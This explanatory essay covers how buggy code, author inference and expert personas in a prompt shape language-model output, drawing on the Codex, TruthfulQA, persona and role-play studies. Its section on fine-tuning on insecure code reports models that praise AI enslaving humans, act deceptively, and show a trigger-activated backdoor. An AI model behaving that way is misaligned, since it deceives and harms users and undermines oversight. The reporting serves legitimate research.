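# How Context Quality and Expert Personas Affect Language Model Performance

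## What a prompt supplies to a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. The context is everything the model receives before it starts writing, such as instructions, examples, code, and earlier conversation. "Prompt" usually means the same text from the point of view of the person who wrote it. The same model can do the same task well or badly depending on what the context contains, and researchers disagree about which parts matter, how much, and why.

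In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave small programming tasks to Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public Python code. Above each task they placed three functions that solved unrelated tasks. The functions were either all correct or each contained a small mistake of the kind that working programmers make. For example, one function was meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but the faulty version used the variable `s` instead of `i`, so it sorted the whole sentence once for every word. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty functions than after the correct ones, even though nobody had asked for buggy code.

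The two kinds of prompt differ in context quality, which is how correct and skilled the material in the context is. Context quality might matter because of what developers train a language model to do.

### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ is the text so far and xᵢ is a token that might come next. To write a paragraph, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the paragraph is complete.

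In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of existing documents. At each position, they compute a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

This penalty favours accurate prediction, whether the text is good or bad. Suppose that at some point in a loop, 80 programmers out of 100 write the right comparison and 20 write a wrong one. A model that gives the right comparison a probability of 0.8 gets an average penalty of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.99 gets 0.93, because it is penalised so heavily on the 20 files with the mistake. Training therefore pushes the model towards making the mistake about as often as people make it.

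The training text contains both good and poor work. Chen and colleagues took Codex's training data from the code-sharing site GitHub, which they note holds plenty of poor code. According to OpenAI's 2023 announcement *GPT-4*, that model's training data included "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, weak and strong reasoning".

However, good and bad writing tend to cluster in these documents. Careless programmers write several careless functions in a row, and a good textbook tends to be good on every page. Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Some contributors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a model cannot predict it well by mixing all the beliefs together. It has to infer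 from an article's opening sentences which kind of author is probably writing, then continue with propositions that such an author would believe.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, extend this in *The Persona Selection Model* to all the data that developers use to pre-train a model. To continue a worked multiplication correctly, a model must know how to multiply. To continue a forum discussion, it needs some representation of the people in it, with their goals, styles and dispositions. The paper compares the resulting model to a novelist who can write many characters. Some characters are good at mathematics and others are not, and a model that has learned to predict both must be able to write as either. A real model may not always identify the right character, and Andreas says that the models of 2022 inferred such things much less cleanly than his toy case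 would suggest.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It treats instructions as text to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Given a single quiz question, it may well continue with another, since quiz questions usually come in lists. OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 needed careful prompting to answer questions at all.

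Careful prompting can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen helpful conversations in the context before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the conversations made a helpful reply the likely continuation.

Developers of today's assistants go further and train the base model again. This later training, called post-training, alters the weights, which no prompt can do. It has three main forms:

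- **Example answers** (supervised fine-tuning). The model trains on requests paired with good responses. This is still imitation, though of text that the developers have chosen.
- **Human ratings** (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). People compare answers from the model. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it.
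- **Checkable rewards** (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). An automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a known numerical answer, decides whether the output is correct, and the model earns a reward only if it is.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave RLVR its name in *Tülu 3*. They trained a family of open models first on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and last with verifiable rewards. The second stage used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a relative of RLHF that adjusts the language model directly from such pairs, without a separate reward model. RLHF and DPO are commonly called preference tuning. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, says that example answers teach form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

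RLVR differs from the other methods in its relation to human writing. For example, it rewards a program only for passing its tests, regardless of whether people would typically write it that way. It works only where a machine can check the answer, so it has mostly been used for mathematics, code and precisely worded instructions.

The date of a study therefore matters. In 2023 OpenAI judged that GPT-4's capabilities came mainly from pre-training and that human feedback steered them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A finding about Codex, which was not trained on human ratings or checkable rewards, concerns a system much closer to a pure predictor than any current assistant.

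### Showing and telling

Someone who has a fixed model and wants better output from it can work on the context in two quite different ways.

A prompt can show the model good material, usually through demonstrations, worked examples placed in the context before the real task. For example, it might contain three solved problems followed by an unsolved one. Earlier text can also serve as a demonstration without anyone intending it. When a programmer opens an old file and asks for one more function, every earlier function in the file is in effect a demonstration, including any with bugs.

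A prompt can also give the model an expert persona, which is an instruction that assigns it a skilled role, such as "You are a mathematician". Developers often put such lines in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's input and sets the model's default behaviour. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, give "You are a helpful assistant" as the familiar example. They also distinguish prompts that assign the model a role ("You are a lawyer") from prompts that describe its audience ("You are talking to a fireman"). Only the first kind is an expert persona.

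Marks and colleagues use "persona" more broadly, for any character that a model can simulate, including the Assistant, the character whose replies are shaped by post-training. In their terms, typing "You are a mathematician" into a modern chatbot adds a role to this existing character. A base model has no such settled character.

Demonstrations contain evidence of skill, but they also contain a format, a set of conventions and sometimes a usable method. To isolate the effect of quality, an experimenter has to keep the rest the same, so Chen and colleagues compared correct and faulty solutions drawn from the same small pool of problems. A persona, by contrast, is a few words long and contains nothing about how to do the task. If it helps, it must do so by changing which of the model's existing abilities appear in the output.

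### Reasoning steps and temperature

Two further features of a set-up affect results, and a fair test of either method has to hold them constant.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The best-known version, which Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the sentence "Let's think step by step". Because a language model predicts each token from the text before it, every step it writes becomes context for the next, and it predicts the final answer from its working as well as the question. More recent models do this without the added sentence. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes using reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to produce and refine its own chain of thought. Asking for step-by-step working may therefore help a model from 2022 a good deal but add very little to one that already works this way.

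Sampling temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 100%. In the loop example above, the right comparison had a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2. With the same model and prompt, the right one comes up about 85% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and about 99.9% of the time at 0.2.

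If 80 programmers in 100 had instead made the mistake, a low temperature would have made the model nearly certain to make it too. A low temperature gives the most common continuation, which may be good or bad depending on the training text and the context. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 in the experiment with faulty functions, so a few unlucky draws probably don't explain the worse code.

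### Two yardsticks: HumanEval and MMLU

Much of the evidence on buggy context uses HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. Each problem gives a function's name, a short description of what it should do and, usually, a few examples. The model writes the body, and the researchers run it against hidden unit tests, which check whether the function returns the right output for a given input. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because solutions to many published exercises were already on GitHub, and so in the training data.

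The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single program from the model passes every test, averaged over the problems. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, the researchers generate n programs for each problem (200 in the Codex paper), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

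where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, the plain share of programs that pass. Problems differ enormously in difficulty. For the largest Codex model, the chance of a pass was 0.9 on a problem about adding one to every number in a list and 0.005 on one about decoding a scrambled string. A change in pass@1 can therefore come from a small improvement on many problems or from a large one on a few.

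In a comparison that Lambert and colleagues published in late 2024, several models already solved more than 90% of HumanEval's problems within ten attempts. Better context can raise such high scores only slightly, though worse context can still lower them noticeably.

Persona studies often use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing among the four options gets 25%. Zheng and colleagues chose MMLU partly because its range of subjects let them test whether a persona from the matching field, such as a lawyer for a law question, does better than an unrelated one.

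A HumanEval answer runs to several lines of code, and one mistake anywhere can make it fail. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a clearer or better organised explanation earns no credit, and a model that lacks the relevant fact can do little more than guess. An effect on one test may therefore not appear on the other, which complicates any comparison between showing a model good material and telling it to be an expert.

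### Where people differ

Most researchers would accept the account of training given so far, but they disagree about what follows from it. In the Codex case, the model may have inferred a careless author from the mistakes in its context and written code of similar quality. Or the mistakes may have made the input strange enough to disrupt the model, as a badly garbled prompt would. Either explanation would account for worse code, so that result alone doesn't show which is correct.

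If a model can write as many kinds of author, giving it an expert persona should produce skilled work, and plenty of prompting advice assumes that it does. Sceptics reply that a persona may change an answer's tone and structure but not its accuracy, particularly when post-training has already pushed the model towards correct answers.

A model underperforms when it gives worse output than it can be shown to produce on the same task. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because the model could have served the user better and did not. Whether that word suits a system that only continues text in the most likely way is partly a question of definition, but the answer affects whether one expects the problem to shrink or grow as models become more capable.

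The last dispute is over how much a prompt can improve a model's output. If a model learns from the whole range of human writing, a prompt that points to the best of that range might raise its output well above the average, but it is unclear how far. It is also unclear whether any wording could take a model past the best work in its training data, or whether that would require further training that rewards correct answers directly.

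## The view that a model matches the quality of what it is shown

A model that learns by predicting human text should continue careless code with more careless code. On one view, a model's output generally matches the quality of the material in its context, so even a capable model will write badly wherever bad writing is the most likely continuation. This view also implies that the model could have written better code and would have done so in a different context.

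### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues built their test from HumanEval, which already has a correct reference solution for each problem. They took the first 30 problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote a subtly buggy solution for each. For each prompt, they drew three of these problems at random, excluding the one under test, and placed their descriptions and solutions above the new task. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. A third kind of prompt contained only the new task. They ran Codex models of different sizes on 158 problems (the count in their appendix; the full set has 164) at a temperature of 0.2.

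The bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character, were easy to miss. One function should list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The faulty version works when the first planet is nearer the Sun, but given Earth and then Mercury, it returns an empty list instead of Venus. The code's layout looks normal, so a reader has to work through the cases to find the problem.

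Some prompts also include a comment directly above the new task: "#instruction: write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". This makes it clear that the user wants correct code. Without the comment, one could argue that a user with a faulty file might want the new function to be consistent with the old ones.

Chen and colleagues' graphs show that Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones, and that this gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with three correct ones.

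The result with no examples implies that even an ordinary prompt influences the quality of the code. On the matching view, a model given only the task writes code of roughly the standard that follows such tasks on GitHub, which is below the best it can do. This result is weaker evidence for the view than the gap between correct and buggy examples, because three solved problems also show the model how HumanEval descriptions are laid out and how literally to take them.

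The growth with model size is harder to explain as incompetence, since larger models are better programmers. But part of it may arise because smaller models have fewer correct answers to lose. With an ordinary prompt and a single attempt, a Codex model with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) solved 13.2% of HumanEval, and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%.

The researchers had predicted this outcome from how Codex was trained, expecting it to complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, and to introduce such flaws at some rate even after fairly good input. They call the result misalignment and doubt that the bugs simply confused the model, since such bugs are common on GitHub, but both judgements are open to dispute.

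Two smaller observations by Chen and colleagues fit the same pattern. They trained a related model to write descriptions of code, and some of its descriptions read "I just found this function online" or "This test is not correctly written and it's not my solution." These are useless as documentation, but some people on GitHub do write such things where a description would go. The researchers also looked at malicious Python packages that attackers had published under misspelled versions of popular names. Codex rarely suggested malicious packages in general, but when the prompt already contained the beginning of a misspelled name, it completed the misspelling.

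### A mixture of careful and careless authors

A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate prediction alone could produce this behaviour. Suppose careful authors wrote 70% of the training files and put a bug in 10% of their functions, while careless authors wrote the other 30% and put a bug in 60% of theirs. Each file has one author, and the model gets no label for the author's type.

With no context, the model can only average over the two kinds:

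P(bug) = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25

Now suppose the context contains three buggy functions. A careful author would write three in a row with probability 0.10³ = 0.001, and a careless one with probability 0.60³ = 0.216. Bayes' rule says to multiply each of these by the share of files that the kind of author wrote:

- careful: 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007
- careless: 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.0648

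The two add up to 0.0655, so the probability that the author is careless is 0.0648 / 0.0655, or about 0.989. The chance of a bug in the fourth function is again an average over the two kinds, with these new weights:

P(bug | three buggy) = 0.011 × 0.10 + 0.989 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59

Three clean functions move the estimate the other way. A careful author writes three clean functions with probability 0.90³ = 0.729, and a careless one with probability 0.40³ = 0.064. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.5103 and 0.0192, which add up to 0.5295. The probability that the author is careless is now 0.0192 / 0.5295, or about 0.036, and

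P(bug | three clean) = 0.964 × 0.10 + 0.036 × 0.60 ≈ 0.12

| Functions already in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Probability that the next function has a bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25% |
| One buggy | 72% | 46% |
| Three buggy | 99% | 59% |
| Three clean | 4% | 12% |

The next-token penalty is lowest for a model whose predictions match the last column, so training pushes the model towards those numbers. Their order matches the Codex results, which were best after clean examples, worse after none, and worst after buggy ones. Little evidence is needed to shift the prediction, since a single buggy function accounts for well over half of the calculated rise from 25% to 59%.

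The instruction to write correct code can be added to the calculation as evidence about the author. After three buggy functions, the odds that the author is careless are about 93 to 1. Suppose that a comment asking for correct code appears five times as often in careful authors' files as in careless authors' files. The odds then fall to about 19 to 1, and the chance of a bug falls from 59% to 57%. The experiment also found a slight improvement. This calculation treats the instruction as just another line of the file, which is reasonable for Codex but much less so for an assistant trained to follow instructions.

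This view also fits the finding that bad examples hurt larger models more. A model that can't tell buggy functions from clean ones would produce bugs 25% of the time whatever examples it saw. The gap between 12% and 59% can appear only if the model can detect the difference, and on this view larger models detect it better.

The illustration is simplified. Real programmers don't come in two kinds, and models also make mistakes because a problem is too hard for them, whoever they are imitating. The percentages also assume a temperature of 1. If a bug depended on the choice of a single token, a temperature of 0.2 would turn the 59% into about 87% and the 25% into less than 1%, so Codex could do hardly any worse with no examples than with correct ones. Real functions can go wrong in many places, which makes the effect of a low temperature less extreme. Still, the no-examples result doesn't follow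 from the calculation as clearly as the other findings do.

### Simulators and agent models

Two accounts from 2022 turn this reasoning into a general description of language models. The first is by an online writer known as janus. Early writers on AI safety had sorted hypothetical AI systems into types, such as agents, which pursue goals, and oracles, which answer questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, janus argued in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, that models like GPT do not fit any of these types.

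According to janus, a model like GPT is a simulator, and the characters and authors that appear in its output are what it simulates. The model is like the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does during an exam. The student's wrong answer doesn't mean that the laws of physics are bad at chemistry. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model shows what one simulated author did under one prompt. A different prompt might produce an author who gets it right, so a test score under any single prompt can understate what the model can do.

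The simulator account also gives a reason to expect that a larger Codex would imitate a careless programmer more closely than a smaller one. A simulated author can't be more capable than the model that produces it, but it can be far less capable. A model that is better at prediction should also predict incompetent people more faithfully.

For any of this to work, a model has to be able to infer something about authors from their text. In an informal test described in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus gave the base version of GPT-4 the text of comments from an online discussion and measured the probability it assigned to each true author's name. The probability was about 92% for gwern, a prolific writer on that forum, and about 6% for Beth Barnes, another participant. Jacob Pfau pointed out in reply that gwern was a particularly easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site.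 Two people are a tiny sample, and the 6% may be closer to the normal case. But the matching view only requires a model to tell careful writers from careless ones, which is a much coarser distinction than identifying individuals.

Andreas makes a more cautious version of the case in two claims. The first is that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context. The second is that these representations then affect what the model writes. He emphasises that neither claim implies that language models are humanlike in general.

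He tested both claims on his imaginary encyclopedia, whose authors believe one set of propositions, a second set, or both. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. By the fifth token of an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, which supports the first claim. To test the second claim, he set the network's starting state to the average for articles by the first kind of author, and 89% of the articles it then wrote were consistent with that author's beliefs.

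In this experiment, a trained network does something close to the careful-and-careless calculation. It was trained without author labels, and it learned to track authors because doing so improved its predictions. The experiment is a toy, with a made-up language and only three possible authors. Andreas finds a more natural example in earlier work by Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted whether reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the matching attitude.

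Larger models of the period were less reliable. Andreas quotes a passage by a 2022 version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says he never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, then recalls that she always made it for him when he was a child. No single person with a consistent memory would write that. He attributes many bad outputs from such models to the model losing track of the author in this way. A model's output can therefore be poor even when the model is not imitating a poor author.

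### Truthful and untruthful authors

The same idea applies to factual answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports that models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a generic question-and-answer prompt. Truthfulness rose to 58% with a prompt that presented the answers as coming from a Professor Smith after careful thought and included truthful answers to other questions. It fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither of these last two prompts contained any information about the test questions.

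So unrelated material raised or lowered the accuracy of the answers depending on its quality, as it did for code. But the helpful prompt combined good examples with a description of an expert, so the result can't show which of them improved accuracy. Even with that prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong.

With the generic prompt, the larger models were less truthful than the smaller ones, which resembles the Codex size trend. But *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites later work by Wei and colleagues, who found that truthfulness started to rise again beyond a certain size. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating from the Codex graphs, which stop at 12 billion parameters.

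Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model can separate true from false statements without labels because reliable sources have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model could therefore group these sources together and work out from the context whether the current text belongs to the reliable group. The researchers call such a group a persona. It is broader than an expert persona in a prompt, because it covers everyone who writes in a similarly truthful or untruthful way.

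Their first test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and trained a simple classifier to predict whether each answer would be truthful, using only the model's internal state after it had read the question and before it had written anything. The classifier scored about 65% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. This was better than chance, and the score rose as Alpaca read more of the question. They take this to mean that the model had already inferred, to some extent, what sort of author would answer. The signal is weak, and they suggest that it probably reflects the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

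They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer a question about climate, so any improvement had to come from something more general. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% with human graders, who were stricter. Training on untruthful answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on two control sets of ordinary questions and answers brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the result.

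Joshi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. Putting twenty truthful examples in the context raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not. This is some of the most direct evidence that showing a model good material can have the same kind of effect as lightly training it on good material.

On a second set of questions about common misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training cut it to 31%. The harm from untruthful training thus carried over to the new test much more clearly than the benefit of truthful training. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may also have been superficial, because many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

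To find out what kind of training data this requires, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial equations. Each equation began with a label for the agent that produced it. Each operator had two possible meanings, one of which they designated as true. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time on every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about the rest, with little overlap between agents.

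They then tested the model on an operator for which the training data had no examples from certain agents. In the first version, the model carried each agent's habits over to the new operator, so it gave correct answers for agents who had been right on other operators. In the second version there was no clear pattern. The model could assign a false answer to the most truthful agent because the agent most similar to it in the data was wrong on that operator.

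This condition also applies to code. Earlier bugs help predict bugs in the next function only if programmers who make one bug tend to make more. If every programmer on GitHub had the same bug rate, the careful-and-careless calculation would give the same answer whatever the file contained, and an accurate predictor would ignore earlier mistakes in the file.

Their last experiment with the equations comes closest to supporting the claim that the better answer was available all along. They trained one classifier to read the true answer from the model's internal state and another to read the false one. The first was right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, and the second 79% to 96%. Control classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation did far worse, at about 46% and 25%, for truthful and untruthful agents alike. The small model appeared to compute both answers and then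 produce the one that suited the agent.

If Codex worked this way, it would have had the correct function available internally while it wrote the buggy one. The researchers left larger models to future work, and their result may not carry over directly to Codex. Their true and false answers were equally easy to compute, whereas correct code is usually harder to write than buggy code. A function is also many tokens long, and a model may not have anything like a complete correct version in its internal state before it starts writing.

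### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Another result about code comes from training rather than prompting. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned post-trained assistants, chiefly GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability, which it doesn't mention.

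The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and acted deceptively. On a selected set of open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or hostile to human interests, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The effect varied a lot between models. In the discussion below their post, the researchers put it at only about 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and said they had not been able to reproduce it in GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini.

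Two control experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. In the second, they kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model also showed no misalignment in the main evaluations.

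The second control matters most for the idea of author inference. The assistant's code was identical in both sets, so the vulnerabilities alone can't explain why the models generalised differently. The sets differed in the kind of person who would write that code in that situation. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program without saying so is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is a helpful teacher. A model that had learned to predict authors would generalise differently from the two, and these models did. In the careful-and-careless calculation, authors differ only in skill. This result suggests that the inferred author may also have intentions and a moral character.

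In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had a language model continue number sequences under a system prompt that told it to be "evil and misaligned". They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone, which included some with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model also showed signs of misalignment, although the effect depended more on the format of the test questions.

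Author inference is an interpretation of these findings, and the researchers say a full explanation is still missing. The subtitle of a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025), suggests a different cause, that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Erosion alone would have to account for why the secure and educational versions did no such damage. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with one they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. That model complied with such requests far more often but acted more aligned on a range of other tests, so losing the habit of refusing doesn't seem to fully explain the misalignment.

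Fine-tuning is only partly analogous to prompting. It changed the models' weights, so the new behaviour could appear in any later conversation, including ones with no code in them, although the models still acted aligned some of the time. The three buggy functions in the Codex experiment influenced only the text that came after them, and deleting them from the prompt would have removed their effect. The fine-tuning also used 6,000 examples, compared with three in the prompt. In one experiment, though, something in the context could still determine how a fine-tuned model behaved, as in prompting. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if a particular trigger appeared in the request, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

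The author's apparent intent also differs. An off-by-one error is usually careless, while an undisclosed security hole in every answer looks more like malice. The insecure-code result is therefore not evidence that opening an ordinary buggy file will turn an assistant hostile. On the matching view, the assistant will probably write more bugs, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex.

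## The case that expert personas improve answers

Supporters of expert personas hold that naming a skilled author in the prompt brings out knowledge and habits that the model already has but does not use by default. An early example appears in *What is the single best way of improving your GPT prompts?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. A friend of the writer asked GPT-4 about the Norwegian author Jon Fosse and got a wrong answer. When he repeated the question and asked for an answer from a Fosse expert, the reply was very good. One retry is weak evidence, since the model can give a different answer to the same prompt.

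According to *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a guide for prompt writers, expert personas improve more than an answer's style. A prompt about a medical question might ask for the views of a clinician, a medical researcher and a public health expert, and combining them is supposed to make the answer deeper and more accurate. The experiments behind such claims mostly date from 2023 and used models now several generations old. A much larger evaluation followed in 2026.

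### Children, mechanics and subject experts

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, asked models to answer as particular people, with the phrase "If you were a" followed by a persona. Their main model was Vicuna-13B, an open chat model of the time.

One experiment used MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For a question on high school computer science, the persona could be an expert in that subject, an expert in another science subject, an expert from an unrelated field, or a neutral figure such as "person" or "average student". The researchers took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. The model wrote no reasoning, so the persona could not have helped by prompting it to work through the steps.

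The persona of an expert in the matching subject was the most accurate in all four areas of MMLU, and experts from the same field did better than experts from unrelated fields. The pattern was weaker in subjects the model could barely handle, such as high school macroeconomics, where even the matching expert scored close to chance. A persona can therefore only help a model use knowledge it already has.

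The neutral baseline in this experiment also consisted of personas. If the "average student" persona made the model answer like an average student, it lowered the baseline and accounted for part of the expert personas' advantage. The comparison shows that the choice of persona matters, but not how an expert persona compares with no persona at all.

The other two experiments varied the persona's age. In one, Vicuna played a game with two slot machines of unknown value, ten plays per game, as personas aged from 2 to 60. Average winnings rose with age up to 20 and did not change significantly from 20 to 60. The younger personas also explored more, as children do in psychological studies. In the last experiment, models described types of bird and car, and an image classifier matched photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's descriptions, accuracy on 196 types of car was about 4% when the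 persona was two years old and 54.9% when it was twenty. This experiment also compared a car mechanic with an ornithologist, and each persona's descriptions worked about twice as well as the other's in its own field.

ChatGPT also described cars better when playing a man than when playing a woman, so a persona can bring in stereotypes from the training text along with knowledge. Most of the largest differences in the study are drops in performance. For example, ChatGPT could describe cars well but did worse when playing a toddler. This is good evidence that a persona can lower performance, as buggy code did for Codex, but weaker evidence that one can raise it above the default.

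### A custom expert for every question

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, claimed that such prompts can "drastically" improve answers. In their method, the model first writes a detailed description of the person best suited to the question, guided by three sample descriptions. It then answers the question with this description in its context. They used this method with GPT-3.5 to answer 52,000 instructions, and used GPT-4 to compare 500 of the answers with ordinary ones. GPT-4 rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer better 23% of the time.

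The descriptions contain much more than a job title. For a question about the structure of an atom, the model described a physicist who can explain protons, neutrons, electrons, shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer then ended with the forces, which the ordinary answer had left out. One of the three sample descriptions was for a request to list five effects of deforestation, and it named five effects. The model is in effect outlining its answer before writing it, which may well be useful, but the benefit could come from the outline rather than the expert persona.

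The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108 for ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of thoroughness, but GPT-4 may have preferred some answers just for being longer. With a generic instruction to imagine being an expert in the field, answers averaged 109 words. The comparison also did not check answers against known correct ones. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the method on reasoning benchmarks and found an average gain of only 1%, which was not statistically significant.

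Xu and colleagues also trained a small open model, ExpertLLaMA, on the expert answers. On 80 test questions, it earned about 96% of ChatGPT's score, again with GPT-4 as the judge, though they say this figure needs more rigorous validation.

Long et al. (2024), in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, have the model invent several experts, answer as each of them, merge the answers, and select the best from the merged and individual versions. It is hard to attribute any gain from this method to the personas, because generating several answers and keeping the best one can help without them.

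### Role-play as a trigger for reasoning

The most influential explanation of why personas might raise accuracy comes from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. They told the June 2023 version of ChatGPT that it was an excellent math teacher and the user was one of its students. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted this role, chose the most convincing one, and placed the role prompt and that reply before every question. Other tasks had their own roles, such as a coin that always knows which side is up for a task about coin flips.

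Role-play beat the plain question on ten of twelve benchmarks and roughly tied on the other two, where accuracy was already above 97%. The percentages of correct answers on selected benchmarks are below. AQuA contains algebra problems with five answer options, GSM8K and SVAMP contain school arithmetic, and "last letters" asks the model to join the last letters of several words.

| Task | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Role-play |
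|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Last letters | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Shuffled objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

On the last three tasks, ChatGPT usually answered a plain question without showing its working. Role-play led it to work step by step, and accuracy rose by 29 to 60 points. On the other nine tasks it already showed its working, and the average gain was about 3 points. Kong and colleagues conclude that role-play implicitly triggers chain-of-thought reasoning. They add that it can produce better reasoning than the explicit instruction "Let's think step by step", as on AQuA, where that instruction made almost no difference.

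In their tests on AQuA, accuracy varied with the wording of the persona. Telling the model to be a math teacher gave 57.1%. A fuller description of the teacher and the student raised this to 60.2%, and adding a reply in which the model accepted the role raised it to 61.4%. Adding a sentence about the wonders of mathematics to that reply gave the final 63.8%. That last gain is about six questions out of 254, and because the researchers compared these wordings on AQuA itself, the published score is probably slightly too high.

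They also varied the role while keeping the format of the dialogue:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Math rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |
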